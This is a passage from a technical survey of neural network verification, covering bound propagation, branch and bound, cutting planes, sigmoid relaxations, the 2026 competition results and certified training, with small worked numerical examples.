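over the square, where s is the slope for unit 2. Gradient descent lowers s from CROWN's choice of 1, where the bound is 3, to 0.5, where it is 2. The verifier can stop adjusting at any point, because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

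Optimised slopes can even give tighter bounds than the LP. An LP solver uses fixed ranges l and u for the hidden units, while alpha-CROWN also improves the slopes that determine those ranges. If a1 - a2 were the pre-activation of a unit in a second layer, the better slope would lower that unit's u from 3 to 2 and shrink its triangle.

### Carrying the splits into the bound

When a verifier splits a unit, substitution replaces its ReLU with the correct straight line for each case. Unlike an LP, however, it ignores the condition z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so it still maximises over the whole input region.

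A third hidden unit in the small network shows the effect. Let z3 = x1 - 0.5 and change the output to

y = 4·a3 - a1 - a2

This output is never positive. If x1 is at most 0.5, a3 is 0. If x1 is larger, a1 + a2 is at least 2·x1, so y is at most 2·x1 - 2. In the case with units 1 and 3 on and unit 2 off, y = 3·x1 - x2 - 2, which reaches 2 at (1, -1), above a class boundary of 0.5. That input violates the condition that unit 2 is off, but plain substitution doesn't enforce the condition. Every unit already has a fixed state, so the verifier has no units left to split and can't complete the proof.

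Xu and colleagues proved that, for this reason, branch and bound with such bounds alone is incomplete. Their verifier falls back on an LP solver when splitting stops helping or too many unsettled cases accumulate (12,000 in their experiments). *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for the solver by adding each split condition to the bound with a multiplier.

If unit 2 is off, z2 is never positive, so adding -β·z2 to an upper bound can't make it too low for any β ≥ 0. For a unit that is on, the term is +β·z. Wang and colleagues state the result as a lower bound on the output. The matching upper bound is

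y ≤ (a + Pβ)·x0 + q·β + c + ε·‖a + Pβ‖₁

- x0 is the reference input and ε the largest change allowed to any input.
- a and c are the coefficients and the constant from ordinary substitution.
- β holds one multiplier for each split unit.
- P and q express the split units' pre-activations, with the signs above, in terms of the inputs.
- ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

In the example, x0 is (0, 0), ε is 1, a is (3, -1) and c is -2. With only the multiplier β for unit 2, the bound is |3 - β| + |β - 1| - 2. At β = 0 the bound is 2, the same as with plain substitution. At β = 1 it is 0, which proves the property for this case. Gradient descent finds a good β the same way it finds good slopes.

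The multipliers can also show that a case is impossible. No input turns units 1 and 2 off and unit 3 on, because the first two are both off only if x1 is at most 0, and the third is on only if x1 is at least 0.5. With multipliers of 2 + t for the first two units and 2t for the third, the bound on y is -2 - t. This bound falls without limit as t grows, which can happen only if the case contains no inputs.

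If the ranges l and u are held fixed, the bound with the best slopes and multipliers equals the bound from the LP with the split conditions. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that their branch and bound is complete as well as sound.

### Which unit to split

The order of the splits can greatly affect the number of cases. In the three-unit network, the best triangle bound over the whole square is 1. Splitting unit 3 first settles the property in two cases, because y is then at most 0 when the unit is off and at most 2·x1 - 2 when it is on. Splitting unit 1 first leaves the bound at 1 on both sides. If the verifier splits unit 2 next and doesn't update the range of z3, all four cases still have a bound of 1, and it needs eight cases instead of two.

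Trying every split in full would take too long, so verifiers use faster ways to choose one. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each unit would improve the bound and picks the unit with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from such a ranking, bounds the cases they would create, and picks the one with the largest improvement. Another approach trains a graph neural network to choose the split.

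Wang and colleagues ran the same bounding method with BaBSR and with FSB on a CIFAR-10 classifier. FSB needed an average of 208,018 cases per property, compared with 509,609 for BaBSR, and took about half the time.

Unlike DLV's choice of extreme dimensions, these rules only reorder the search, so they leave out no inputs.

### Cutting planes

Splitting on one unit at a time does not address the error that comes from relaxing units separately. A cutting plane can reduce this error. It is an extra linear inequality that removes part of the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. The joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 2 from the previous section is a cutting plane, and adding it is enough to prove the original property without any splits.

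Cutting planes can also involve the on/off variables d of the MILP encoding. In the three-unit network, unit 3 can be on only if unit 1 or unit 2 is, so

d3 ≤ d1 + d2

General MILP solvers generate such inequalities automatically, but they bound each case slowly. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines these solvers with bound propagation in a method called GCP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN gives each cutting plane its own multiplier, as beta-CROWN does for split conditions, so a graphics processor can handle inequalities over units in any layers.

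Meanwhile, the commercial solver CPLEX runs on the CPU with its own splitting switched off and searches only for cutting planes. It derives them for the whole region, so they remain valid in every case. The main search continues without waiting for CPLEX and adds new cutting planes as they arrive. GCP-CROWN bounds the easiest cases first, while most verifiers start with the hardest, so that CPLEX has more time to find strong cutting planes for the hard cases.

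### What each improvement gained

A common benchmark, oval20, has 100 robustness properties to prove for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows average results with a limit of one hour per property. Each row after the first adds one improvement to the row above.

| Bounding method | Time, Base network | Cases, Base network | Timeouts, Base network | Time, Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
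| LP solver | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 seconds |
| Substitution with optimised slopes | 695 seconds | 119,523 | 17% | 106 seconds |
| Multipliers for splits | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 seconds |
| FSB instead of BaBSR | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 seconds |
| Cutting planes | 4.1 seconds | 2,581 | none | 3.9 seconds |

The average time fell by a factor of about 580 on the Base network and 710 on the Deep one from the first row to the last. The true factors are probably larger, because a property that timed out counts as only 3,600 seconds. However, hardware may explain part of the speedup, because several of the times come from the papers that introduced each method, which used different hardware, and the LP solver had no graphics processor.

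The LP-based verifier bounded fewer than one case every two seconds, while beta-CROWN with FSB bounded about 1,760 per second. Beta-CROWN succeeded by examining many more cases and bounding each one quickly. Cutting planes instead reduced the number of cases on the Base network by a factor of about 80, but they saved less than two seconds on the Deep network, where beta-CROWN needed only 41 cases on average.

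A verifier can also stop the search early and report the images it has verified so far. The next table compares this approach with a single CROWN bound and with a semidefinite program on 200 images per network. The last column gives the share of images on which an attack found no failure.

| Network | One CROWN bound | Semidefinite program | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
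| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 65.0% |
| Photographs, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 47.5% | 53.0% |

On the digit network, branch and bound recovered almost all the precision that the single relaxation had lost. Beta-CROWN took 21 seconds per image on that network, and the semidefinite program took more than 20 hours. The gap on the second network remains wide, and some of the images in that gap may have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

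*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cutting planes during the search from cases the verifier has already settled. In the three-unit network, for instance, once the verifier has settled the case with units 1 and 2 off and unit 3 on, it can add the constraint d3 ≤ d1 + d2, which rules out that combination in every other branch. According to the paper, BICCOS solves benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods and outperforms many competition tools.

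### Splitting the input region

A verifier can cut the input region into boxes and bound each one. In the small network, cutting x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes. Recomputing the ranges for each box gives triangle bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which prove the property.

Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each pixel once in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would create 2^784 boxes, so verifiers for images usually split units instead.

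Cuts parallel to the axes can also fail with only two inputs. An example is the previous section's network, x1 + max(0, x2 - x1), which computes the larger of its inputs and had a triangle bound of 1.5 instead of 1. However finely a verifier cuts the square, the box at the corner (1, 1) still contains points on both sides of the line x1 = x2, so the bound there approaches 1 but never reaches it.

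Hjort and Rezine (2026) cut along such slanted lines in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*. Their tool, DCut, bounds an unstable unit by linear functions of the inputs and cuts where these equal 0. It then rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis and bounds the network again. On the side where x2 is larger, the rotated box also contains points outside the original square, so the bound is still 1.5. But the unit is always on there, and DCut uses this fact in the original coordinates to reduce the output to x2, which is at most 1. The other side works in the same way, so one cut proves the property.

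In deeper layers, a unit's lower and upper lines usually differ, so splitting leaves a third piece between the two cuts where the unit may still be unstable. DCut is sound, but Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that it will finish.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the tests. In one test, DCut settled 64 subproblems and ReluVal 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the tests, because it solves LPs to place each cut. These LPs involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, but ReluVal needs no LPs. They suggest adding their cuts to stronger tools, such as those based on beta-CROWN, but did not test this.

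### Merging units and splitting them again

Refinement can also start from a smaller network. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge hidden units so that the output can only increase. If the merged network's output y stays below a threshold, so does the original's.

Suppose p and q are outputs of earlier ReLUs, so neither is negative, and the network computes

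max(0, 3p - q) + max(0, 2p - 2q)

The merged unit takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones, which gives 2·max(0, 3p - q). At p = q = 1, the original network outputs 2 and the merged network outputs 4. Merging works only for units that affect the output in the same direction, so the method first duplicates units until each has a consistent effect. This can make the network up to four times as large before merging starts.

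If the verifier finds a counterexample in the merged network, the tool runs the original network on the same input. If the counterexample is spurious, the tool separates one of the merged units and runs the verifier again. In the worst case it separates them all and returns to a network equivalent to the original, so the process always ends if the underlying verifier does.

Elboher and colleagues added this method to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and gave each ACAS Xu query a 20-hour limit. On 90 queries about safety properties, the combination solved 58 and Marabou alone solved 35. On 900 robustness queries, the combination solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893. For the robustness queries that both solved, the combination cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. Merging therefore made easy robustness queries faster but left more of the hard ones unsolved.

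*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) added a second way to simplify the network, which replaces a unit with a constant equal to its upper or lower bound. This can lose less precision than merging. In the paper's small example, a network that outputs 5 on a certain input outputs 15 after one merge and 7 after one replacement. Liu, Xing and colleagues report that their tool was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than that of Elboher and colleagues.

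### Why the worst case stays exponential

The number of cases can grow exponentially even with perfect choices of which unit to split. For example, if we add the outputs of n copies of the small network, each with separate inputs, the sum never exceeds 2n, but the triangle bound is 3n.

Suppose we want to prove that the sum stays below 2n + 0.5. A copy's bound falls from 3 to 2 only after the search has narrowed that copy to one of the three cases used to verify the single network. If even one copy still has a bound of 3 and the others have bounds of 2, the total is 2n + 1 and the proof fails. The verifier therefore has to check every combination of the copies' cases, which makes 3^n cases, or 59,049 for ten copies and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Computing the bounds faster shortens the time per case but doesn't reduce the number of cases.

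If the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2 were added once for each copy, a single bound would be enough for the whole sum. But verification is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find enough inequalities of this kind to make splitting unnecessary for every network.

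## How are sigmoid networks verified without an exact encoding?

A verifier can bound a sigmoid above and below with straight lines over an interval from l to u that contains its pre-activation. It then substitutes those lines backwards through the layers, as it does for ReLUs, so the solver never has to handle an exponential. The verifier cannot fix a sigmoid as on or off, as it can a ReLU.

### Where the lines go

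The sigmoid bends upwards where z is negative and downwards where z is positive. Over an interval where z is positive, the chord (the straight line joining the curve's points at the two ends of the interval) lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. Over an interval where z is negative, these positions are reversed.

Intervals that contain 0 are harder because the curve bends both ways. In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, worked out which upper line leaves the smallest area above the curve:

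1. Use the chord if it is no steeper than the curve at u. On [-2, 0.5], for example, the slopes are 0.201 and 0.235.
2. Otherwise, use the tangent at the midpoint if it isn't below the curve at l. On [-1, 3], the tangent at 1 has height 0.338 at z = -1, where the curve is at 0.269.
3. Otherwise, use the tangent that passes through the curve's lower end.

The area under a straight line is its height at the midpoint times the width of the interval. A valid upper line cannot be below the curve at the midpoint, and the midpoint tangent touches the curve there, so the tangent minimizes that area. The lower line follows by symmetry.

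In the small sigmoid network, both pre-activations lie in [-2, 2]. The chord is steeper than the curve at 2, and the tangent at 0 passes below the curve at -2, so the third case applies. No formula gives the point where the tangent from the lower end (-2, 0.119) touches the curve, so the method approximates it in steps. Starting at z = 2, it draws a line from the lower end to the curve at z, then moves to the positive z where the curve has the same slope as that line. Repeating this gives z = 2, 1.068, 0.920 and 0.917. The tangent at each of these points is a valid upper line, so the method can stop after any step.

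The final line is a ≤ 0.204·z + 0.527. Adding the two units gives

y ≤ 0.408·x1 + 1.055 ≤ 1.463

The true maximum is 1.462 and the interval bound is 1.762, so this single calculation proves that y stays below the class boundary of 1.5.

The gap is small because x2 cancels in the sum and because y is largest when both pre-activations are 1, close to the point where the line touches the curve. The line is looser elsewhere. At z = 2 its height is 0.935 and the curve's is 0.881, so a later unit that received only a1 would start from a bound that is 0.055 too high. The gap also grows with the interval. On [-10, 10], the best line by area is up to 0.48 above the curve, almost half of the sigmoid's range.

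### Two verifiers built on such lines

Henriksen and Lomuscio's VeriNet keeps one linear formula for each unit, computed as if all earlier units were on their lower lines. It also records how much each earlier unit could add or subtract by moving to its upper line. In the small network, the formula for y is 0.408·x1 + 0.945 and each hidden unit can add at most 0.055, which again gives an upper bound of 1.463. An LP solver then needs only the formulas for the outputs. If the solver finds a possible counterexample, VeriNet tests it on the real network. If it is spurious, VeriNet searches nearby by gradient descent.

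VeriNet proved significantly more cases robust than DeepPoly on a sigmoid network and a tanh network, each with 3,000 hidden units. The VeriNet paper gives its better bounding lines as the most likely reason. The comparison slightly favours VeriNet because DeepPoly accounts for floating-point rounding and VeriNet does not.

A year earlier, Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of Classification Deep Neural Networks via Linear Programming*, had put the constraints for all layers into one LP. For each unit they shifted the tangent at the midpoint up and down to get two lines that enclose the curve, and they kept the constant limits from interval arithmetic. On [-2, 2] the upper line is a ≤ 0.25·z + 0.619, which is so loose that the LP's bound on y is 1.738, barely better than the interval bound.

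They tested digit classifiers with 40 to 100 units in each hidden layer, allowing changes of up to 0.2 to a 5-by-5 block of pixels in the top left corner. The table shows the share of images that each method settled, by proof or counterexample. The last column gives the results for their extension of Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 method.

| Layers | LP | Interval arithmetic | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
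| 5 | 87.90% | 83.88% | 64.65% |
| 7 | 61.33% | 43.11% | 29.07% |
| 10 | 34.65% | 14.19% | 12.40% |

The LP's advantage grows with depth, but at ten layers the LP still settles barely a third of the images. The test is also easy, because the corner of a digit image is mostly blank.

The final LP in their paper, as printed, maximises the margin between the correct label and the others when it should minimise it, so it finds the safest input instead of the most dangerous one. Since the reference input always has a positive margin, this LP would report every image as robust. The reported shares of robust images are well below 100%, so the program they ran was presumably different.

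### Which line is tightest?

Several groups have claimed to have the tightest lines, using different definitions of tight. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared VeriNet's lines with those of Lin and colleagues and of DeepCert, a tool that makes the two lines parallel where it can. On 20 existing sigmoid networks, VeriNet's lines gave the largest average proven radius on 13 and DeepCert's on 7, with differences of less than 3%. As with ReLUs, a smaller area between each unit's lines doesn't guarantee a better result for the network.

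Their own rule uses the tangent at the upper end of the interval when the interval contains 0 and the chord is not valid. This line can leave a large area above the curve, but it never overstates the unit's largest output. The small network shows the trade-off:

| Upper line on [-2, 2] | Slope | a1 is at most | y is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint tangent, moved up (Lin and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.881, from the constant limit | 1.738 |
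| Tangent through the lower end (Henriksen and Lomuscio) | 0.204 | 0.935 | 1.463 |
| Tangent at z = 1 | 0.197 | 0.928 | 1.462 |
| Tangent at the upper end (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.105 | 0.881 | 1.552 |

The last line is exact for one unit but can't be used to prove that y stays below 1.5. The tangent at z = 1 gives the true maximum of y, but it is a poor choice for a1 alone.

In one example with the same two hidden units, the property to prove is that 7·a2 - a1 always stays above 0. The true minimum is 0.334, at the input (-1, 1). Bounding each sigmoid with the lines that have the smallest area between them gives a lower bound of about -0.08, so the proof fails. Tangents at the ends of the interval give about 0.16, which proves the property. Mixing the two kinds of line gives the best of the three bounds, 0.307. At the input (-1, 1), z2 is -2, so the second unit needs a lower line that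 is exact at that end of its interval, while z1 is 0, so the first unit needs an upper line that is low in the middle.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define an approximation's tightness for the whole network, by the range it gives for each output. A gradient search can find the best lines for one hidden layer, but with more layers the problem is no longer convex, because the lines in one layer change the intervals in the next. They prove that their simple rule is the best possible for networks in which all the first-layer weights leaving any one input have the same sign and all later weights are non-negative. Every unit in such a network reaches its maximum at the same input, so lines that are exact at the upper ends of the units' intervals are exact at that input. The small network is not in this class, since x2 has weight 1 in one unit and -1 in the other.

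The table shows how much their rule changed the average proved radius on sigmoid networks compared with VeriNet's and DeepCert's lines.

| Networks | Change in average radius |
|---|---|
| 22 with non-negative weights | 2% to 65% larger |
| 11 convolutional, mixed weights | 1% to 36% larger |
| 9 fully connected, mixed weights | 5% to 12% smaller |

The abstract claims an improvement of up to 251.28% in certified bounds. That figure is the increase in the standard deviation of the radius across images, on a tanh network with non-negative weights, so it does not mean that the typical guarantee is 3.5 times as large. The largest gain in the average radius on a sigmoid network was 96.22%, compared with the lines of Lin and colleagues. Non-negative weights also limit accuracy, since networks of this kind trained on CIFAR-10 were only about 40% accurate.

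If the best line depends on the rest of the network, a verifier can search for it, as alpha-CROWN does with the slopes of ReLU lines. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* makes this possible for many functions without a hand-made rule for each. For an upper line, its method, SLiR, takes any slope s and shifts the line until it is above the curve everywhere on the interval, so the lowest valid offset is the largest value of act(z) - s·z there. To compute a safe offset, SLiR needs only a limit on how steep the function gets or a list of its critical points. Gradient descent can then adjust s, which in the small network would move towards 0.197. SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

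### Splitting leaves a curve

Better linear bounds can't remove the gap in general, so verifiers also split the problem into smaller cases. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that VeriNet is complete for ReLU networks, but for sigmoid networks they prove only that it is sound.

Splitting a sigmoid unit's input range narrows the gap between its two bounding lines but never reduces it to 0. For the unit with range [-2, 2], the lines are 0.055 apart before any split. After a cut at 0, the sigmoid still curves between 0 and 2, and the lines around that half are about 0.04 apart. A second cut, at 1, leaves gaps of about 0.007 from 0 to 1 and 0.012 from 1 to 2. Each halving of a short interval divides the gap by roughly four.

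The verifier also has to add each split condition to the bound, as with ReLUs. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies branch and bound to neural networks in nonlinear feedback systems, uses the multipliers from beta-CROWN to do this.

### Refining only where a counterexample appears

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 tool narrowed its boxes everywhere whenever it found a spurious counterexample. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues instead refine their approximation only at the counterexample.

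One method starts by bounding each sigmoid with a pair of lines, then runs an existing verifier, Marabou, to search for a proof. If Marabou returns a counterexample, some sigmoid outputs in it may not match their pre-activations. For each such unit, the method adds a bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve at that pre-activation. Two segments are always enough to exclude the false value without excluding any real one. The method adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round.

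Suppose the class boundary in the small network is 1.4625. The first relaxation allows y = 1.4627 at the input (1, 0), where both units output 0.7314 instead of the true 0.7311. The new bound on each unit passes through (1, 0.7311), with slope 0.105 to the left of that point and 0.197 to the right. With the old lines also kept, y is at most 1.4624, so the second round proves the property.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on four sigmoid networks that classify digits, starting from a multi-unit relaxation called PRIMA. The table shows how many of 99 images each version proved robust within 30 minutes per image.

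| Network | PRIMA | With refinement | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 100 | 52 | 65 | 107 to 120 seconds |
| 9 layers of 100 | 57 | 96 | 136 to 324 seconds |
| 6 layers of 200 | 65 | 75 | 198 to 261 seconds |
| Small convolutional | 56 | 63 | 101 to 158 seconds |

They developed the method for another purpose, checking a classifier on all the foggy or sheared versions of an image that a generator can produce. To do this, they join the generator to the classifier, and image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoid or tanh units. Their generators had 784 sigmoids for digits and 3,072 for colour photographs. With refinement, they could prove robustness to about 5% to 13% more distortion than by splitting only the ReLUs. Giving every sigmoid a detailed piecewise bound from the start was much slower, as boxes were in the experiments by Grundt and colleagues. The guarantee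 also depends on how well the generator imitates real fog.

### Branch and bound for any smooth function

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound on graphics processors beyond ReLUs. Its method, GenBaB, splits the range of a pre-activation at a chosen point, updates the bounding lines on each side and enforces the split with multipliers.

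A ReLU has only one sensible place to cut, but a curve has many. VeriNet cuts a sigmoid where its output is halfway between its values at the two ends. GenBaB looks for the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the lines on both sides. On the interval from 0 to 6, with chords below and midpoint tangents above, the results are:

| Cut at | Rule | Area left |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | | 1.22 |
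| 1.09 | Halfway in output (VeriNet) | 0.49 |
| 3 | Middle of the interval | 0.32 |
| 2.25 | Smallest area (GenBaB) | 0.24 |

Searching for the best split point during verification would take time, so Shi and colleagues compute the points beforehand for a grid of intervals and store them in a table. Each new model needs only one table, whatever the number of inputs. Choosing the point that gives the smallest area is a rule of thumb, but a poor choice only makes the search longer. To choose which unit to split, GenBaB estimates the new bound from linear bounds it has already computed.

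Splitting helped most with strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine units, GenBaB verified 60% of the properties, up from 4% without splitting. Over an interval that contains several waves, no pair of bounding lines is much tighter than the constants -1 and 1, so splitting it a few times helps a great deal. GenBaB also handles tanh, GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) and multiplications of two unknowns, which occur in LSTMs and transformers. It is part of alpha,beta-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2023 and 2024. In 2026, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* still described case splitting as typically used for piecewise-linear units, though it also works for others.

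### What finitely many splits can settle

If a property holds with some margin, finitely many splits are in principle enough to prove it. Cutting the input region into small enough boxes makes every unit's interval short, which brings the total error below the margin. This can still take an exponential number of boxes. If the property fails because y exceeds the boundary somewhere, y also exceeds it at all nearby inputs, so a search that keeps halving the boxes and testing their centres will eventually find a counterexample.

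The remaining case is a property that holds with no margin. Take a network with one input x between -1 and 1 and

y = sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(-x)

which equals 1 for every x. To prove that y never exceeds 1.001, a verifier can cut the range of x into eight equal pieces. For 1.00001 it needs about 70. For a boundary of exactly 1, no number of pieces is enough, because on each piece the two upper lines add up to more than 1 somewhere. This limit belongs to the method and not to the question, which is decidable for one hidden layer of sigmoids and open for deeper networks.

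In practice, GenBaB stops when it reaches its time limit, and VeriNet can also return "underflow" when it has split the problem so finely that floating-point numbers can no longer separate the cases. Neither result shows whether the margin is zero or only too small to resolve in the time available.

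## How large a network can be verified now, and what does the proof cover?

In the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition, the tool alpha,beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the benchmark for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. DLV had been able to search only a tiny fraction of the possible changes in this network. But alpha,beta-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties unresolved on two small transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, so the number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether a verifier will succeed.

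### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. All thirteen tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of them used one with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The proposers of each benchmark set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds per problem for some tiny networks to an average of 20 minutes for VGG16. Many image classifiers had a limit of 100 seconds per image.

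Alpha,beta-CROWN settled 93.8% of the problems, by proof or counterexample. Vibecheck settled 92.1%, PyRAT 79.4% and NeuralSAT 78.2%. Almost a third of the problems involve networks with about 4,000 parameters, and without those alpha,beta-CROWN's share falls to 90.9%. Several image benchmarks also exclude the problems that a single CROWN bound could prove. The percentages therefore describe a hand-picked set of problems rather than networks in general.

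The clearest progress is on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Reluplex spent 110 hours on one property and timed out on four of the networks. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The next table shows alpha,beta-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | What can vary | Proved | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
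| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | between one and all of 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators joined to a checker | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 inputs, in small ranges | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 inputs, each from -2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | pixels, as the camera moves slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | all pixels, slightly | 139 | 38 | 23 |
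| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | all pixels, slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | all pixels, by 1 to 15 steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | all pixels, by 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 inputs, often in wide ranges | 139 | 47 | 0 |

A tool can settle many verification problems without proving robustness in any of them. Alpha,beta-CROWN settled 80% of the traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any of those classifiers robust.

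### A large network on a small region

A sum of a million copies of the small ReLU network is easy to verify if every copy's input stays within 0.25 of (0.5, 0). All two million units then stay on, so one pass through the network gives the exact maximum. If the inputs can range over the whole square, splitting without cutting planes can take billions of cases for only twenty copies.

The competition's largest networks are mostly easy to verify for similar reasons. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the whole input square into small boxes. Many of their weights are also zero. For the indoor classifiers, each region covers only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A proof holds for every image in the region, but a robot's camera will move much further.

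The VGG16 proofs are harder to interpret because the benchmark's description does not give the size of the changes they cover. Some proofs cover changes to a single pixel and others cover changes to all of them. If even 1% of the network's roughly 13.6 million ReLUs were unstable, that would be 136,000 units, about 70 times as many as in the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified with a MILP solver. Most likely the regions were small enough to leave few units unstable, or the network's margins were wide enough for loose bounds to succeed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) still describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

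One benchmark makes verification harder without changing what the network computes. A tool called Relusplitter replaces stable units with unstable ones that together have the same effect. For example, a unit whose pre-activation z always lies between 1 and 3 can be rewritten as

max(0, z - 2) - max(0, 2 - z) + 2

which always equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. Alpha,beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of the Relusplitter problems, while PyRAT settled 94.

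Memory sets another limit. Bound propagation keeps the weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on the graphics processor, and a layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried two ways of spreading the load over two processors:

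- Splitting both the weights and the coefficients halved the peak memory. However, the verifier then had to use interval arithmetic for some hidden units, and on a six-layer digit network one of the output bounds shifted by 792.
- Splitting only the weights, and reassembling each layer just before use, saved 34% to 39% of the peak memory on wide networks and left every bound exactly the same.

With the weights split over multiple processors, they completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the table. They also found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights during case splitting. Splitting the weights further will therefore not be enough to reach much larger networks.

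### Sigmoids, transformers and text

The leading tools can now handle sigmoid units, at least in networks that also contain ReLUs. Six tools settled all 72 problems about sheared digits. These problems use the generator-plus-classifier design that Wu and colleagues developed for their sigmoid refinement. Alpha,beta-CROWN also settled all 194 problems on networks, some with sigmoids, for database and video-streaming software. It settled 68 of 69 on power-grid networks that combine ReLUs with sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. The competition report's overview of the benchmarks lists no tanh networks.

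Even very small transformers are still hard to verify, because the verifier has to bound the products in their attention layers as well as the curved functions. The two transformers in the competition have two and three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier. Both classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and the verifier checks only changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

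The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems in a transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for alpha,beta-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark may not expose unsound tools, because its designers removed most of the images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so the 200 claimed proofs need independent confirmation.

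In the competition's text benchmark, verifiers check only a classifier that takes its input from a language model. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has 128 ReLUs, sorts these lists into two classes. One of the benchmark's two datasets concerns questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated reworded versions and found the smallest box that contains all their lists. Alpha,beta-CROWN proved that the class stays the same throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in 662.

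These proofs cover the small classifier, not the language model. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box of inputs being checked, and a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

### Training a network to be provable

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. Suppose the small network's weights on x2 were w and -w instead of 1 and -1:

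- z1 = x1 + w·x2
- z2 = x1 - w·x2

For any w between 0 and 1, the true maximum of y on the square is still 2, while the interval bound is 2 + 2w. At w = 0.25 the interval bound is 2.5, which proves the original property without splitting. The units also stay stable over a larger region. Around (0.5, 0), both are always on up to a distance of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

The drawback is that x2 now has little effect on the network's output. At the input (0, 1), for example, the output falls from 1 to 0.25. If the correct class depends on x2, the network will make more mistakes.

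Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain how current methods balance provability against accuracy. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere in the region, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. An attack gives a lower bound on it, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound. Training on attacks alone produces accurate networks that are hard to verify, and training on interval bounds alone produces provable networks that are less accurate. The leading methods therefore combine the two, for example as

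(1 - α)·(loss under attack) + α·(loss from interval bounds)

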